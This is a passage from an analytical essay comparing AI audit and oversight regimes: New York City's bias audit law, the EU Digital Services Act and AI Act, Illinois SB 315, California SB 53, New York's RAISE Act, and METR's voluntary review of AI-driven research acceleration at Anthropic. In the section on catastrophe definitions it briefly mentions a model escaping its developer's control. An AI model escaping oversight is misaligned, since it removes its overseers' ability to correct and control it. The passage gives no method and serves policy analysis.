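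A ban can be enforced without finding a victim or measuring a loss. Rite Aid had to stop using facial recognition even in shops where nobody had complained. But legislators can ban only the uses they have thought of, and they would have to weigh the harm to people like Rite Aid's customers against the benefits of software that works well. A ban on emotion recognition at work is easy to write, but it would be much harder to write one that covers an applicant whom ten employers reject because of a pattern in her data that none of them has noticed.

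## Do stronger audit mandates work better?

New York City's bias audit law has small fines and no pass mark, and its regulator mostly acts on complaints. Newer laws in Europe and the United States have larger penalties, wider scope or both, so they could show whether the faults found in New York come from one weak law or from auditing itself. Most of them are too new to provide that evidence. As of December 2026, only the European Union's rules for very large online platforms have led to several rounds of compulsory audits.

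### The largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and LinkedIn. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each of them to have an independent audit at least once a year at its own expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met all its duties under the relevant chapter of the act and any codes of conduct it has signed. The European Commission decides which platforms are covered, so they can't declare themselves exempt as New York employers can.

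The act also addresses some of hired auditors' conflicts of interest. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Google and Meta both chose the accounting firm EY for their first audits, which they published in November 2024.

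For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform can fail because of a poor advert archive even if the auditor found nothing wrong with how it handles discrimination. Readers therefore have to look up the conclusion on the duty they care about.

According to *Doing Audits Right* (2025), a platform that gets a bad result must correct the problems, document what it did in an implementation report, and undergo re-evaluation. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. The auditor can't fine anyone, but the Commission can. In *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, an advertisement for its own audits, Grant Thornton warns customers of fines of up to 6% of global annual turnover, which would be €3 billion for a company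 with a turnover of €50 billion. Even a 1% chance of such a fine has an expected cost of €30 million, so a large platform has a much stronger reason to obey than a New York employer that wants to hide a bad audit.

### What auditors can say about systemic risk

The act covers many more kinds of harm than an impact ratio measures. Platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. If LinkedIn showed adverts for well-paid jobs mostly to men, for example, that would be a risk for LinkedIn to assess and for its auditor to ask about.

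But the auditor has no threshold like the four-fifths rule to apply. She has to decide whether LinkedIn looked for the risk carefully enough and responded reasonably. A positive conclusion would mean LinkedIn had met its duty to assess and reduce the risk, but LinkedIn could still be showing the adverts unequally.

The published conclusions on systemic risk are also hard to compare. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes a set of decision trees for judging effects on fundamental rights, finds that the field has no methodological framework for assessing systemic risks. Without shared standards, it argues, an audit is only as credible as the auditor's own tests and evidence. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about LinkedIn's adverts without either breaking the rules. The AI Now Institute had already made a similar complaint in 2023, that "systemic risks" was too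 vague a benchmark.

*Doing Audits Right* concentrates on how auditors sample content and judge whether it is legal. The choice of sample can decide whether an audit finds that a small group is being excluded. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 posts at random from those a platform has removed, and five of them are in Maltese. Moderators wrongly removed 10% of the whole sample but two of the five Maltese posts. At a 10% error rate, chance alone would produce two or more mistakes in five posts about one time in twelve, so the auditor can't conclude much. If she had drawn 200 Maltese posts, she could have told whether the platform was silencing Maltese speakers.

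The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, an inadequate advert archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, not for a systemic risk. The case came from the Commission's own investigation, which it opened almost a year before the first audits appeared. The fine should help outside auditors, who need the archive and the data, but it is better evidence for having a regulator that investigates than for compulsory audits.

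### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the hiring tools that the Digital Services Act mostly leaves out. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, as the mole-rating software would be. AI also counts as high-risk when its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration.

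Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the vendor) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The data requirements include looking for and correcting biases that could lead to discrimination.

For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider carries out this check itself. It compares its quality management system and technical documentation with the requirements, declares that the AI system conforms, and registers it in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list that can require an outside assessment body. Even a biometrics provider can usually assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards.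 Under this law, Workday could certify Candidate Skills Match for the European market without an outside assessment.

A provider can also decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk to anyone. This resembles the loophole in New York, where employers judge for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision. The EU's version is tighter because the provider must write down its reasons and register the system, authorities can ask for the reasons, and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. An outsider could at least find out that the company had claimed an exemption, which nobody could do for most of the 391 employers the Cornell students searched.

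A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority would first have to doubt the company's own paperwork, and many member states were slow to set up their authorities.

### Who writes the standard?

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it has met the requirements the standard covers. A rule to examine data for "possible biases" gives little guidance on how large a gap between groups is too large, so committees at two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, will decide much of what it means in practice.

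The standards are badly late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to that August. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. By 21 October 2026, one standard for high-risk systems had appeared and the rest were still in development. The finished standard covers quality management at organisations that provide AI, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it addresses how a company runs itself rather than how its products affect people.

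### What the rights assessment adds

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment comes closest to what critics of narrow audits want, because the deployer does it for a particular setting. Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer must describe the process the system will be part of, how long and how often the system will be in use, the people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they might suffer. The deployer must also explain who will oversee the system and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the authority.

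A welfare office could use this assessment to ask about claimants who never finish an online form, whom a test of the software's accuracy would miss. But the office answers its own questions, and the assessment includes no rule for which answers should stop the project.

The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public employment agency such as Barcelona Activa would have to assess a high-risk system, but an ordinary private employer wouldn't, so the duty wouldn't help most people in Derek Mobley's position.

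### Later than planned

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list. The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay to missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have left companies having to comply without knowing how.

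A vendor that puts a type and model of AI system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling it after that date without an assessment, until the vendor significantly changes the design. A vendor with an unassessed hiring tool therefore has a reason to release it by November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

The amendment lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help auditors by reducing the gaps in the records that made New York's ratios so uncertain. But one condition is that no other party may access the data, which could make it hard to give the records to an outside auditor. Deployers also have no obligation to look for bias.

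Not all critics of the act want it to be stricter. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it already demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave Brussels more time. Someone who wants stricter audits can agree with the second criticism, because waiting another sixteen months doesn't improve the rules.

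### Illinois, New York and California

American states have meanwhile passed audit and disclosure laws for a different group of companies. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which includes only a handful of the largest AI companies.

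These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent third-party auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. Carahsoft explains that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

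Cooley (2026) sees a shift from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders verifying those reports, much as the Digital Services Act requires. The shift is real but limited because developers write the frameworks they must follow, so an auditor could confirm that a company kept all its commitments without assessing whether those commitments were good.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek these fines. The smallest developer that the audit rule covers has $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

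California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have similar rules on frameworks and transparency, and neither requires an audit. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required an annual audit. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Illinois also chose 72 hours.

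### What counts as a catastrophe

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Illinois closely follows California's and New York's definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

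Bias and exclusion are not on the list. If employers used one company's model to screen CVs and it wrongly cost older applicants $2 billion in wages, that wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, because nobody died and lost wages aren't damaged property. The loss would also build up over thousands of decisions rather than in one incident. As in negligence law, the precautions a company has to take depend on how loss is defined.

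The omission matters because the same models can cause both kinds of harm. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favored some groups of job applicants over others. An auditor working under SB 315 could have full access to those models' successors but no reason to test them for this bias.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No auditor has yet worked under the Illinois law, but a voluntary review this autumn gives some idea of what such work might involve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. Regulators worry about this because a company whose AI helps build the next model could advance faster than outsiders can assess the risks.

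According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

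METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main calculation used an index that combines many benchmarks, and gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration.

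Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, since a detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace would help its rivals, and a faster race could itself be dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason. Outsiders can't tell which motive was behind the redactions, and METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

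The terms were still better than some hired auditors get. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and had the right to say when redactions affected a finding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and describes their job as closing the gap between their understanding of its systems and the company's.

METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. Brinsa reports that in August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, which METR read, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models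 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public document would have had little reason to suspect this.

So access made a difference without a legal mandate, at least at a company that wanted the review. A company with more to hide could have refused to let METR in, and Anthropic could stop giving access at any time. Illinois will make auditors mandatory in 2028, but the public version of those audits will be redacted too, and readers may have the same trouble with them.

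### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who is checked | Against what | By whom | Consequence | Sociotechnical harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Auditor the employer hires | Up to $1,500 a day for breaking the law, nothing for a bad ratio | Unequal selection by race and sex |
| Digital Services Act audit | Very large platforms and search engines | Duties in the act, including on systemic risk | Auditor the platform hires | Platform must respond, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of turnover | Discrimination, privacy, elections, public health and others |
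| AI Act conformity assessment (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI | Requirements in the act, through standards | Usually the provider itself | No lawful sale without it, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Bias and other threats to health, safety and rights |
| AI Act rights assessment (from December 2027) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Risks the deployer identifies | The deployer itself | Deployer must notify the authority | Potentially any fundamental right, in the setting where the system is used |
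| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Largest AI developers | The act and the developer's own framework | Third party the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None; catastrophic risk only |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE | Largest AI developers | The law and the developer's own framework | No required auditor | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | None; catastrophic risk only |
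| METR's review | Anthropic | No legal standard | METR, unpaid | Publicity | None; pace of AI research |

The regimes that define harm most broadly rely on self-assessment or have no agreed test, while New York's has an exact test for a very narrow harm. Larger fines and a stronger regulator could get more audits done and discourage companies from hiding them, but neither determines what auditors should measure.

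### Which harms should come first?

One argument for giving severe risks priority is that some harms leave no chance to learn from the first mistake. A court can eventually order back pay for rejected applicants, but it can't compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. Journalists and researchers can also find discrimination in old hiring records, whereas an auditor has to identify a model that could help build a weapon before anyone uses the model. If METR is right that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, auditors have less and less time to do this. These audits are also cheap, because they involve a few rich companies rather than the many thousands of employers in New York.

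The opposing view is that auditors and legislators are shifting their attention from people whom software harms now to disasters that might happen. Events in 2026 give this view some support. Colorado repealed its duty of reasonable care before it took effect, the EU postponed its rules for hiring tools, and Illinois passed the first state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. None of the new American audits would test for the kind of adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found in Pymetrics's recommendations.

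Timing doesn't show that one caused the other. The EU blamed missing standards for its delay, and Colorado's law had been facing a federal lawsuit. Most evaluators who measure the pace of AI research would not otherwise be calculating impact ratios for employers. Nobody appears to have counted how many auditors work on each kind of harm, so the claim that auditing capacity is shifting from one kind to another is still a guess. There is better evidence, at least in the United States, that new legal duties are shifting.

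The two aims compete less than the argument implies. By Learned Hand's reasoning, both kinds of audit are worth doing if each costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, and the companies pay for most of them. Access is the hardest thing to get. Once an AI company has let an auditor in to test its models, running a few thousand matched CVs through them would add little to the cost.

Legislators would have to require that test, and Illinois has made it harder for cities to do so. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the pre-emption of local AI regulation among the act's distinctive features. If courts read the pre-emption broadly, Chicago couldn't pass its own version of New York City's bias audit law, even if that version had a pass mark and a better regulator.
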